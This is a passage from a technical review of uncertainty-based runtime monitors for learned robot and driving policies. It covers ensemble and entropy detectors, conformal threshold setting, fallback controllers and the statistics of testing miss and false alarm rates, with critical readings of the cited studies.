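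In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, STAC was the only method to reach a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The variance of the policy's output did poorly because both successful and failed runs could have high variance. In a box-closing task, the variance detected 26% of failures, compared with 99% for STAC. The variance threshold was the 95th percentile of scores in successful runs, so normal variation may have made it too high for most failed runs to exceed, as may also have happened with the policy monitor in the video-streaming test.

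STAC often misses failures in which the robot consistently does the wrong thing, which resemble the unanimous wrong move in the gridworld. Agia and colleagues found that it detected 44% of them, so they added a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together the two detected 93% of these failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms. The vision-language model is slow. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit a person.

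Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that STAC also tends to react when a policy settles on one of several good options. If half the sampled plans go left and half go right, and a moment later all go left, the distribution has changed a lot but nothing is wrong. They use entropy instead of variance or change over time. To compute their score, action-chunk entropy (ACE), they sample a batch of plans, sort the predicted positions into bins and measure how widely the samples spread over the bins.

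An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose ten sampled steering angles split as in the earlier tree example, five at 20 degrees left and five at 20 degrees right. Their standard deviation is 20 degrees, about the same as for ten angles spaced evenly from 31 degrees left to 31 degrees right. But with bins five degrees wide, the first set fills two bins, for an entropy of 1 bit, while the second fills ten, for about 3.3 bits. A policy with two clear options therefore scores much lower than one with no clear plan. However, the entropy would still be 1 bit if one of the two options led into a tree.

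Römer and colleagues combine ACE with a novelty detector in FIPER. The detector is a network trained to imitate the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. It imitates them poorly on unfamiliar observations, and the size of its error is the novelty score. FIPER raises the alarm only if both entropy and novelty are high. A tie between good actions in a familiar scene should produce low novelty, and an unfamiliar scene that the policy can handle should produce low entropy, so neither triggers the alarm. The IDD has a similar aim, but FIPER doesn't have to locate the unfamiliar object or generate a familiar replacement.

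They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Task | STAC | ACE alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

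Entropy beat consistency over time on sorting, stacking and rope folding, which Römer and colleagues describe as tasks with many valid motions, but not on the chair task. They chose each method's time window and threshold type to give the best results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

FIPER, which raises an alarm only when both signals trigger, detected 91% of failures and falsely flagged 35% of successful runs. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm on either signal alone caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. FIPER would miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing in an unfamiliar scene, because only the novelty detector would trigger.

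Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They are so large that training an ensemble of them is expensive. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make an ensemble out of one trained model by adding small random changes to some of its weights. They start from a decomposition like the entropy one, but for the variance of an action $a$ given the input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights:

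$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{many valid motions}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{uncertainty about the model}}$$

Sampling several actions from one model with different starting noise mainly measures the first term. Lee and Har instead keep the starting noise fixed and vary the weights. They run the original model and four altered copies, then measure the variance of the five resulting motions. At a fork, the same noise should usually lead all five models to go the same way, so the tie adds little to the variance. The robot carries out only the original model's motion.

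Fixing the noise doesn't remove the problem completely. The second term in the formula involves each model's average motion, while the detector compares a single motion from each. If the noise puts the policy on the border between going left and going right, slight differences in the weights could make some copies go left and others right. This would look like uncertainty about the model even though both directions are equally good.

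Lee and Har tested the detector on 6,000 simulated runs of a VLA model called $\pi_{0.5}$ in altered scenes. The scores below, for three sets of tasks in which objects had moved, give the probability that a failed run ranks above a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Task set | Different noise, same weights | ACE | Same noise, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relationships | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.961 |
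| Handling different objects | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.640 |
| Different goals | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.891 |

Varying the weights gave the best score in all three sets and the best average over all the altered scenes. Its advantage over sampling was small for spatial relationships, which suggests that having many valid motions wasn't much of an obstacle there. For the object tasks, where the robot succeeded only 21% of the time, sampling was no better than guessing, and varying the weights was only moderately better.

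Other detectors avoid comparing actions. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the model's internal representations, using runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the familiar data, relative to how much those data vary in each direction. This method needs no failed runs or repeated sampling.

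Ties between equally good actions don't affect a detector that only looks for unfamiliar observations, but such a detector can easily flag a successful run as a failure because the situation is new. In the box-closing task, Agia and colleagues tried three detectors that compare observations with those from successful runs. When the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions, all three raised the alarm in every successful run. Training on labelled failures, as in *SAFE*, could help a detector separate novelty from failure. Lee and Har point out that collecting these failures is expensive and possibly unsafe, and that they may not cover the failures that occur later.

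These robot studies are a better guide to real machines than a 10 by 10 grid, but they count a run as a failure when the robot doesn't complete its task. A block left in the wrong place counts as much as a collision with a person, and a successful run may include a near miss. Their detection rates therefore don't directly measure the share of dangerous actions that a monitor would catch.

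## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the fallback

Whichever measure of uncertainty a team chooses, the system needs a rule for acting on it. The usual rule follows the learned policy $\pi$ while the uncertainty $u(s)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise hands control to the fallback policy:

$$\pi_{\text{switch}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } u(s) \le \tau \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(s) & \text{if } u(s) > \tau \end{cases}$$

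The inequalities are reversed for the plain ACV, which falls as uncertainty rises. The team has to choose the threshold and the fallback together, because an alarm helps only if the fallback is safer than the policy in the situation that triggers it.

### Setting the threshold on familiar data

Engineers rarely have examples of the dangers they want the monitor to catch, so they usually set the threshold using data from familiar conditions. They run the trained policy in those conditions, record the uncertainty at each step and pick a percentile. If they have 1,000 values and set $\tau$ at the 950th smallest, about 5% of familiar steps will trigger an alarm. These values should come from runs that weren't used in training. The ensemble members were fitted to the training states and probably disagree less there, so a threshold based on those states would be too low and cause extra false alarms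 in operation.

This method fixes the alarm rate in familiar situations but not the rate of missed alarms, which depends on the uncertainty in dangerous situations. Suppose $\tau$ is 2. The members' spread might always exceed 5 near a fallen lamp post, so the monitor would catch every case. But a low trailer might look enough like a car to keep the spread around 1, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. The alarm rate on familiar data is 5% either way. A threshold of 0.9 would catch the trailer, but the team can't learn this from familiar data.

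Some of the alarms in familiar conditions may also be correct, like those that prevented crashes in ordinary traffic in the intersection study.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the percentile into a guarantee, even for small samples. The team sorts $n$ held-out uncertainty scores, chooses a tolerable alarm rate $\alpha$ and sets $\tau$ to the $k$-th smallest score, where

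$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(u_{\text{new}} \le \tau) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the new situation is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and five of those places are above the 95th old score. With fewer than 19 scores, $k$ is larger than $n$, so there is no score to use as the threshold.

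The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 99 scores per set, the true alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so 3% or 7% would not be unusual. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

The guarantee holds for any shape of distribution, but only if the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An unfamiliar obstacle violates this assumption. A team could use the same calculation to limit missed alarms if it had a sample of dangerous cases. Thirty-nine independent cases would be enough to meet the 2.5% limit in the earlier risk budget if the team set the threshold just below their lowest score. But future dangerous cases would have to be exchangeable with those 39, and nobody can promise that for unanticipated obstacles.

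Sequential control breaks the assumption even in familiar conditions. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so 1,000 steps from ten runs contain less information than 1,000 steps each taken from a separate run. Alarms also change what happens next, because once the fallback slows a vehicle down, the vehicle can reach states it never reached while engineers were recording scores.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) adapts the method to this problem in two stages. The system switches between an ordinary controller, which may be unsafe, and a safety policy trained by reinforcement learning. A learned value function $V$ estimates the margin the system will keep from failure if it follows the safety policy, and a positive value means the system should stay safe.

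The first stage measures how much $V$ overestimates safety. The researchers take one state from each recorded run, which avoids the dependence between neighbouring steps, and simulate the safety policy from there to find the true value $V^*$. The score is $\max(0, V - V^*)$, and $\hat q$ is its conformal quantile. The system then switches to the safety policy whenever

$$V(s_{\text{next}}) - \hat q \le 0,$$

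where $s_{\text{next}}$ is the state that the ordinary controller's action would lead to. If $V$ is 0.3 and $\hat q$ is 0.4, the system switches even though the uncorrected estimate indicates safety.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may still fail, because the recorded runs used a different switching rule from the final one. In the second stage, they therefore fix the final rule, run it from new, independent starting states and record the smallest margin in each run. These runs are exchangeable, although the steps within each run are not. With 999 test runs, the next run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming closer to failure than all of them. Supporting the risk budget's limit of 1 accident in 10,000 missions this way would require 9,999 runs, and the result would still apply only to missions like those in the test.

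### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore isolated ones. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the version with a novelty detector switched to the fallback only after three consecutive steps looked unfamiliar. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 11% of steps, independently of other steps, the chance of three in a row is $0.11^3$, or about 0.13%. Over 89 steps, the average length of the delivery vehicle's successful missions, this rule would reduce the chance of a false switch to the fallback from almost certain to about 10%.

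In practice, false alarms at successive steps are not independent, because whatever caused one is usually still present at the next step. If a false alarm at one step makes another at the next step 80% likely, the chance of three in a row is $0.11 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.8$, or about 7%, and most of the benefit of requiring three in a row disappears.

The rule can also cause missed alarms. The monitor in the earlier example misses an obstacle 30% of the time at each step, so it would have only a 34% chance of detecting it at three independent steps in a row. Correlation between steps raises that chance, since a monitor that detects an obstacle once will probably detect it again.

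Even when the monitor recognises the danger every time, the switch comes two steps late. How much this matters depends on the speed of the system and how often it makes decisions. The table compares a car that plans ten times per second at 30 km/h with a vehicle that decides once per second at 90 km/h, as the truck in the highway study did when it approached the stopped car. It assumes that both brake at 6 m/s², so the braking distance is $v^2/12$:

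| | 10 decisions per second, 30 km/h | 1 decision per second, 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during two extra steps | 1.7 m | 50 m |
| Braking distance | 5.8 m | 52 m |
| Total | 7.5 m | 102 m |

The delay is tolerable in many situations for the slower car, but it almost doubles the stopping distance of the faster vehicle. If the obstacle becomes visible 80 metres ahead, that vehicle can stop in time after the first alarm but not after the third. Two extra steps take about eight seconds for the video-streaming controller, but the worst result is a poor picture or a pause.

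Longer waits make sense when the robot is stuck and nothing gets worse in the meantime. One of the comparison methods in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) alerts the operator when a robot has moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or when it keeps moving but explores no new area for 10 seconds.

*SMARLA* (2023), which predicts the probability that a learned agent will violate a safety requirement, shows the same trade-off without counting alarms. One criterion gives early warnings but many false alarms. Another bases the decision on an estimate that the true probability has only a 2.5% chance of falling below. This minimizes false alarms but detects danger later and misses more of it. A vehicle could compromise by slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only if the alarm persists.

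### Stopping

Stopping is the simplest fallback and often a good one for slow ground robots. It is dangerous for a car with fast traffic close behind, a vehicle halfway across an intersection, or a drone in the air. A system that stops too readily may also never finish its task.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping as a fallback at simulated intersections without traffic lights. The car slowed to a stop whenever its uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile from a validation set. In fairly dense traffic, it succeeded in 76% of runs, compared with 73.5% for the best version without this safeguard. The standard deviation across runs was about 5 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. With a second way of measuring uncertainty during training,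 the success rate was 71% with the safeguard and 72.6% for the best version without it. The safeguard also responded to aleatoric uncertainty, so the test doesn't show whether stopping helps in unfamiliar situations.

### Switching to a hand-written controller

A hand-written controller can keep the system moving after an alarm. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) combined a learned policy with a conventional planner for a left turn across traffic. Ten times per second, the planner generates several possible paths, predicts where the other vehicles will go and discards any path that would lead to a collision. It then picks the best remaining path for comfort and efficiency, or brakes if none remain.

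Their system doesn't switch on uncertainty alone. Ten Q-networks estimate the value of the policy's action and of the planner's action, and the car follows the policy only if three conditions hold:

- The policy's action has at least as high a mean value as the planner's.
- The share of networks that rate the policy's action higher exceeds a set level.
- The networks have trained on both actions a minimum number of times in similar states.

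This improves on the basic switching rule because it checks whether the fallback is any better. In one example, the policy would have accelerated across the junction in a situation for which the networks had no training data. The planner braked almost to a standstill instead, which avoided a possible collision, and the policy took over again less than half a second later.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system at several stages of training, with 1,000 attempts at each stage. Its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%, and it beat the planner at every stage. The policy alone was worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps. Raising the required share of networks above 40% lowered the success rate because the car then followed the weaker planner more often. A stricter threshold can therefore make the system worse if the fallback is poor.

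The planner has been described as a lower bound on performance, but that bound depends on the networks' estimates. If most of the networks overestimate the value of the policy's action, the system will take that action even when the planner would do better. Requiring a minimum amount of training data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Better performance doesn't necessarily mean greater safety, either. Completing the turn earns a reward of 1, while a collision and getting stuck both earn 0. Suppose crossing now has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of a crash, while the planner would certainly get stuck. Networks that had learned the rewards perfectly would all rate crossing higher. The success rate also counts collisions and getting stuck equally as failures, so the rise to 94.8% doesn't show how many collisions the system prevented.

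The planner is unsafe when its predictions are wrong. Its model can be as simple as other vehicles moving in a straight line at constant speed, which would fail if a car turned or braked suddenly. Neither the planner nor the policy would detect an unfamiliar obstacle that the sensors don't report.

### Asking a person or another expert

A person may understand a situation that neither the policy nor a planner can handle, but they need time to notice the alarm and work out what is happening. At 90 km/h, a vehicle travels 125 metres in five seconds. A system that relies on human help therefore needs another fallback, such as slowing down, to keep it safe until the person takes over.

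Asking is also pointless if the person can't help. In another comparison method from *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, the robot therefore asks only if its predicted progress on its own is below 0.2 and the predicted result of human intervention is above 0.2.

Abouelazm and colleagues mainly studied expert advice during training. Their expert was the simulator's rule-based traffic controller, which has access to the exact positions of all vehicles. The agent asks for advice when either its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a percentile of recent values. A fixed threshold would be hard to choose because uncertainty changes as the agent learns.

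Once the agent asks for advice, it follows the expert for a set number of steps, then can't ask again during a cooldown period. When both periods lasted five steps, the success rate in fairly dense traffic was 73.5%, compared with 67.0% for an agent that learned without advice. When both lasted one step, it was 67.3%. The researchers think the agent learns too little from isolated corrections, since one step of a lane change doesn't show it the whole manoeuvre.

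In these results, the agent could receive advice during up to half of training. With a 75% limit, the success rate fell to 64.2%, worse than learning without advice. Letting the agent stop following the expert early, once its own action seemed likely to be better, raised the rate to 72.1%. At the 50% limit, the same option slightly reduced the success rate.

A monitor in operation shouldn't use the moving threshold or the cooldown. If a vehicle drives into fog and stays there, high uncertainty values gradually fill the record of recent values, so the threshold rises and alarms become rarer even though the fog is as thick as before. A cooldown would block alarms just after the first one, when the danger may still be present. Keeping the fallback active for a minimum time is more useful because it stops the system from switching back and forth when uncertainty is close to the threshold.

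The expert can also be wrong. *When to ASK* (2026) used language models as advisers for a learned policy in FrozenLake, a small grid game, and searched for the best uncertainty threshold for each model. The best threshold for the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 0.48, the lowest of any model. On a 7 by 7 grid it was only 0.12, so the agent asked for advice at almost every step and still performed well. Mid-size models needed high thresholds to limit the damage from their bad advice. The exact values are uncertain because the search tried only ten thresholds for each combination of model and grid size. Still, a team that changes its fallback should set the threshold again.

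### Filtering the policy's actions

A safety filter changes the policy's action only as much as necessary. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built one around an ensemble of networks that predict how the system will move. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$ whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal $u$:

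$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \lVert u - v_0 \rVert^2$$

For each ensemble member, the filter calculates a tube, a region around the predicted path that allows for uncertainty. The filter accepts a sequence only if every member's tube stays within the safety limits and ends where a backup controller can keep the system safe.

Tabbara and colleagues use their ensemble in the opposite way. Each member has its own value function and safety policy, and the ordinary controller stays in charge as long as at least one member's corrected estimate is positive. Suppose each of five members wrongly accepts a dangerous action 10% of the time, independently. This rule would accept the action 41% of the time, while a rule requiring all five members to accept it would do so only 0.001% of the time. But if each member also wrongly rejects a safe action 10% of the time, again independently, requiring unanimity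 would block 41% of safe actions. In practice, members make many of the same mistakes, so both rules would behave more like a single member than these figures suggest.

Gronauer and colleagues tested their filter on four simulated tasks during training, when the policy is still trying out new actions. The filter led to far fewer safety violations than other methods. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20%, reduced violations by about another factor of ten, to zero for a pendulum and nearly zero for a drone. Larger ensembles led to fewer violations but made the system more cautious.

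When the filter finds no acceptable sequence, the system continues with the rest of the last one it found. This happened on 0% to 2% of steps in most cases, but on about 39% in the worst case for a two-jointed robot arm. The old sequence is safe only if the predictions behind it were accurate. If the search fails too many times in a row, the filter replaces its strict limits with penalties and can then choose a sequence that breaks those limits.

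The safety argument for the filter assumes that a safe backup controller exists, that disturbances are bounded, and that the ensemble's predictions cover the system's real movement. The researchers call the last assumption very strong because the networks are accurate only where they have data. The safety limits must also include every hazard the filter should avoid. If they omit an unfamiliar obstacle, all the ensemble members can correctly predict a path straight into it, and the filter will accept the action.

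### Telling the policy how uncertain its perception is

A policy can also learn to be careful itself. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained agents to drive 150 metres in a straight line behind cars that braked periodically, and sometimes deleted other vehicles from the agent's view to simulate faulty perception.

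An agent trained only with correct perception always crashed when the car directly in front was invisible. A second agent trained with the faults but received no information about them. It always drove defensively, and when a car in front was invisible, it either crashed or waited until time ran out. A third agent also received a signal identifying the missing vehicles. It braked less than the second agent and followed more closely when the signal showed that its view of the cars ahead was correct, but it completed only 33% of the trials in which the faults varied.

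The uncertainty signal was perfect, and the agent had practised with the same faults it faced in the test. A real uncertainty estimate would sometimes be wrong and wouldn't identify what was missing. This design also has no separate fallback, since the same policy has to interpret the uncertainty and choose the cautious action. In a situation unlike anything in training, the policy's response to a high uncertainty value could be as arbitrary as its other actions, so the system would still need an independent fallback.

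## Testing how often the monitor misses danger or raises false alarms

Testing a monitor means estimating how often it fails to raise an alarm before a dangerous action and how often it raises one before a safe action. Both rates depend on which cases the testers include and how they count them. The gridworld study by Eilers and colleagues is a good example because it is small enough for readers to redo much of the arithmetic.

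### The gridworld test

Eilers and colleagues tested their trained ensemble with the agent and one unfamiliar obstacle on every possible combination of squares. They compared an agent with no monitor, one whose monitor used the plain action count variance (ACV), and one whose monitor used the difference from a familiar version of the scene (IDD).

A missed alarm occurs when the ensemble would hit the unfamiliar obstacle and the monitor raises no alarm. Without a monitor, every such collision counts as a miss. A false alarm is an alarm raised outside a box drawn around the obstacle.

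| | No monitor | ACV | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | 4.161% | 0.386% | 0.245% |
| False alarms | none | 11.49% | 11.22% |

Eilers and colleagues state that the IDD reduced missed alarms by a factor of about 1.75 compared with the ACV and about 20 compared with no monitor. The values in their table give smaller factors, 0.386/0.245 ≈ 1.6 and 4.161/0.245 ≈ 17. They don't explain the discrepancy. The ranking stays the same, but anyone who cites the result should use the lower figures.

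A risk budget requires the share of dangerous cases that the monitor misses, which the table doesn't give directly. Dividing each monitor's rate by the rate without a monitor gives a share of about 9.3% for the ACV and 5.9% for the IDD. The invented risk budget for the delivery vehicle allowed at most 2.5%, so neither monitor would meet it.

Eilers and colleagues suggest a limit of 3 missed alarms per thousand as an example of a stricter safety claim. The IDD meets this limit and the ACV doesn't. But 3 per thousand on their scale means missing about 7% of the dangerous cases. They also don't derive the limit from a hazard, and it happens to fall between the two results.

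It is unclear which cases the averages cover. On a 10 by 10 grid, the agent is next to the obstacle in fewer than 4% of all pairs of positions. If a collision meant hitting the obstacle on the next move, and the average covered every pair, the collision rate without a monitor could not reach 4.16%. The average must therefore cover fewer cases or include collisions further along the route. The three systems can still be compared if they all use the same cases, but the absolute rates are hard to apply to other settings.

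The false alarm rate is high for a system that has to finish its task. If each move had an independent 11.22% chance of a false alarm, an agent starting seven moves from the goal would have at least one false alarm on more than half of its trips.

### Weaknesses in the gridworld test

The test assumes that an alarm always prevents the collision because the agent then takes another route, but no fallback policy was run. According to the table, the IDD monitor's alarms would prevent collisions in 3.9% of cases. If the fallback failed after more than about 1.4% of those alarms, collisions would exceed 3 per thousand even if the monitor performed as reported.

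Tuning and testing also seem to have used the same cases. The researchers adjusted the settings until both monitors had nearly equal false alarm rates, and the paper describes only one set of cases, which already includes every placement. They varied five settings:

- the alarm threshold
- the size of the box around the obstacle
- the share of members that must vote for a collision before it counts as one
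- the treatment of negative IDD values
- the familiar replacement for the obstacle

Only the IDD has the last two settings, which gave the researchers more ways to fit it to the test cases. The box and the voting share affect only the scoring. An alarm inside the box counts as correct even if the agent is moving away from the obstacle, so a larger box turns false alarms into correct ones. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers used the same box and voting share for both monitors.

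The results appear to come from a single trained ensemble, with no intervals to show how much they would vary between training runs. That variation matters because the difference between the monitors is small in absolute terms. Even if the average covered all 9,900 pairs of positions on an otherwise empty grid, the gap between 0.386% and 0.245% would be only about 14 cases. Many of these could be neighbouring squares where the same members make the same mistake. A second ensemble might behave differently at ties, so the IDD's advantage could grow, shrink or disappear.

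Finally, the test uses one kind of obstacle to represent everything unfamiliar. It tries that obstacle in every position, but it doesn't include moving obstacles, obstacles that look almost like familiar ones, or changes that don't involve obstacles. Eilers and colleagues call for further investigation on more realistic applications before anyone treats such results as rigorous evidence for certification.

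### ROC curves and what an average can hide

Comparing the ACV and the IDD at equal false alarm rates is fairer, but it covers only one setting. A monitor that is better at an 11% false alarm rate may be worse at 1%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alarm against the share of safe cases that do, at every alarm threshold. Eilers and colleagues also plotted an ROC curve for each monitor.

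Suppose three dangerous moments have uncertainty scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four safe ones have scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 6.5, the monitor catches two of the three dangerous moments and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 3.5, it catches all three but raises a false alarm in one of the four safe moments. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. In this example, the dangerous moment scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

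A monitor can have a high AUROC and still almost never detect one kind of danger. Suppose nine in ten dangerous moments involve a crate and one in ten involves a low trailer. The moments with crates always score above the safe ones, while those with trailers have the same distribution of scores as the safe ones. The AUROC is $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.95$, but at a threshold that raises false alarms in 5% of safe moments, the monitor misses 95% of the trailers. To catch 99% of all dangerous moments, it would have to raise the alarm in 90% of the safe ones.

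The same problem can arise with locations. The IDD's missed alarms average 0.245% over the grid. If they all happened in 5% of the cases, the rate there would be 4.9%, higher than the average without any monitor. They could plausibly cluster on the diagonals, where ties leave the IDD little room to rise. A test report should therefore give separate rates for each kind of obstacle and each type of location, as well as the average.

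### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Outside a small grid, nobody can test every case, so the miss rate has to come from a sample. If the true miss rate is $m$, a monitor gets through $n$ independent dangerous cases without a miss with probability $(1-m)^n$. To rule out a rate of $m$ or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$(1-m)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)}$$

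For a miss rate of 0.3%, this gives 997.1, so the test needs 998 cases. These are the numbers for that rate and for the limits from the delivery vehicle's risk budget:

| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 |
| 1.5% | 199 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 |

The conformal method needed only 39 cases for the 2.5% limit because it guarantees the limit on average over all the samples a team might have drawn. The 119 cases give 95% confidence that one particular monitor meets that limit.

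A single miss raises the number of test cases needed to show a miss rate below 0.3% from 998 to about 1,580. The team also needs a monitor much better than the limit to be likely to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.245% is within the limit, but it would get through 998 cases without a miss only about 9% of the time. A monitor would need a true miss rate of about 0.01% to pass nine times out of ten.

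Under the risk budget's invented figures, a dangerous case occurs once in 250 missions, so collecting 998 would take about 250,000 missions. Teams therefore have to create the dangers deliberately, usually in simulation, which limits the sample to dangers someone thought of.

The dangerous cases must also be independent of each other, and moving the same obstacle to a new position may not create an independent case. Suppose a team tests 20 kinds of obstacle in 50 positions each and finds no misses. If the monitor either always detects a given kind or never does, the team effectively has only 20 independent cases, which rule out only a miss rate above about 14%.

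The gridworld test covers every placement, so its results for those placements have no sampling error. But it can't provide statistical confidence about other obstacles, scenes or trained ensembles.

### A warehouse vehicle that checks its camera images

In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues at the same institute ran a more realistic test, using a monitor that doesn't compare policies. They simulated a vehicle that fetches goods in a warehouse. A conventional planner plots the route without considering obstacles. The learned policy receives 84-by-84-pixel camera images and should leave the route only to avoid a collision. It earns 100 points for reaching the goods and loses 100 for hitting an obstacle.

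The monitor is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on 20,000 images from the familiar warehouse. The uncertainty score compares how well the network accounts for the current image and for the familiar image it accounts for best. When the researchers introduced obstacles with new shapes and colours, the network reproduced them as blurs, and the scores rose.

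This monitor, like others that detect only unfamiliar observations, isn't affected by ties, but it can't predict whether the vehicle will pass an unfamiliar obstacle safely.

The vehicle drove 10,000 steps, or about 70 episodes, among the unfamiliar obstacles. Uncertainty was high in some of the episodes that ended in a crash and in very few of the others. In the familiar warehouse, it was much lower throughout. But some crashes among the unfamiliar obstacles also had low uncertainty. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues suggest that the policy may have been undertrained for those situations, the monitor may have been inaccurate, or the vehicle may have hit something familiar, such as a wall.

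This is weak evidence of a link between uncertainty and crashes. The researchers scored the last state of each episode. After a crash, an obstacle is probably close to the camera, while a successful episode ends at the goods. The scores may therefore reflect whether an unfamiliar obstacle is in view rather than whether the policy is about to hit it. Scores at the moment of impact also don't show whether an alarm would have come early enough.

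The paper sets no alarm threshold and reports no rates of missed or false alarms. Its 70 episodes would also be too few to show that the miss rate is low. Even if every episode had been an independent dangerous case and the monitor had caught them all, the results could rule out only miss rates above about 4%.

### Benchmarks for unfamiliar situations

Benchmarks compare many monitors on the same faults. In the spacecraft-landing benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, one of the eight detectors measures ensemble disagreement about the next state. Four of the detectors rank differently depending on the performance measure. PEDM also uses an ensemble to predict the next state, but it scores how far the actual next state is from the closest prediction. The time-series detector summarises recent readings with simple statistics, and CUSUM adds up small deviations over time.

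| Detector | Average AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty moments | Average delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 steps |
| Time-series statistics | 0.839 | 38% | 49 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 steps |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 steps |

PEDM is best at ranking faulty moments, but it usually raises the alarm very late, given that an episode has only 334 steps left when the fault begins. Its threshold is the highest score in a set of fault-free runs, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile, so the delays depend on the threshold rule as well as the detector. For ensemble disagreement, the false alarm rate in the table is an average of results ranging from 6% for the easiest fault to 94% for the hardest.

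A detector's score can also depend heavily on how severe a fault the benchmark's designers choose. Mittag and colleagues made the craft move farther at each step than its controls should have moved it. When they increased each movement by 15%, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608, close to guessing. When they increased it by 120%, the AUROC was 0.927.

Many detectors' scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so testers who compare the scores before and after a fault can mistake this drift for a response to the fault. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each score with the score at the same step of a matching fault-free run. For a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, this reduced the average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539. When they labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.812, and ensemble disagreement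 had an AUROC of about 0.67.

The same team's *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* extends the comparison to fifteen detectors and six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. Eight of the fifteen detectors falsely detected faults in fault-free runs. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.958 (interval 0.953 to 0.963). When it caught 95% of faulty moments, it also raised false alarms at 12.8% of normal ones. These figures cover only four kinds of fault, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

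In this study, the researchers avoided two weaknesses of the gridworld test by choosing the severity of each fault without looking at the detectors' results and by fixing their three main comparisons in advance. The study also shows how much repeated training can matter. In a pilot with one policy and no matching of time steps, knowing the agent's actions seemed to raise a detector's AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per task and matched time steps, the gain was 0.010. The IDD's advantage over the ACV would need a similar check.

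Simple methods can do well on such benchmarks. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong existing detectors, with roughly 600 times less computation. An ensemble monitor should at least beat a baseline that needs so little computation. However, the average is complete only when the episode ends, so a team would still have to check how early such a detector can give a warning.

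### Whether detection prevents accidents

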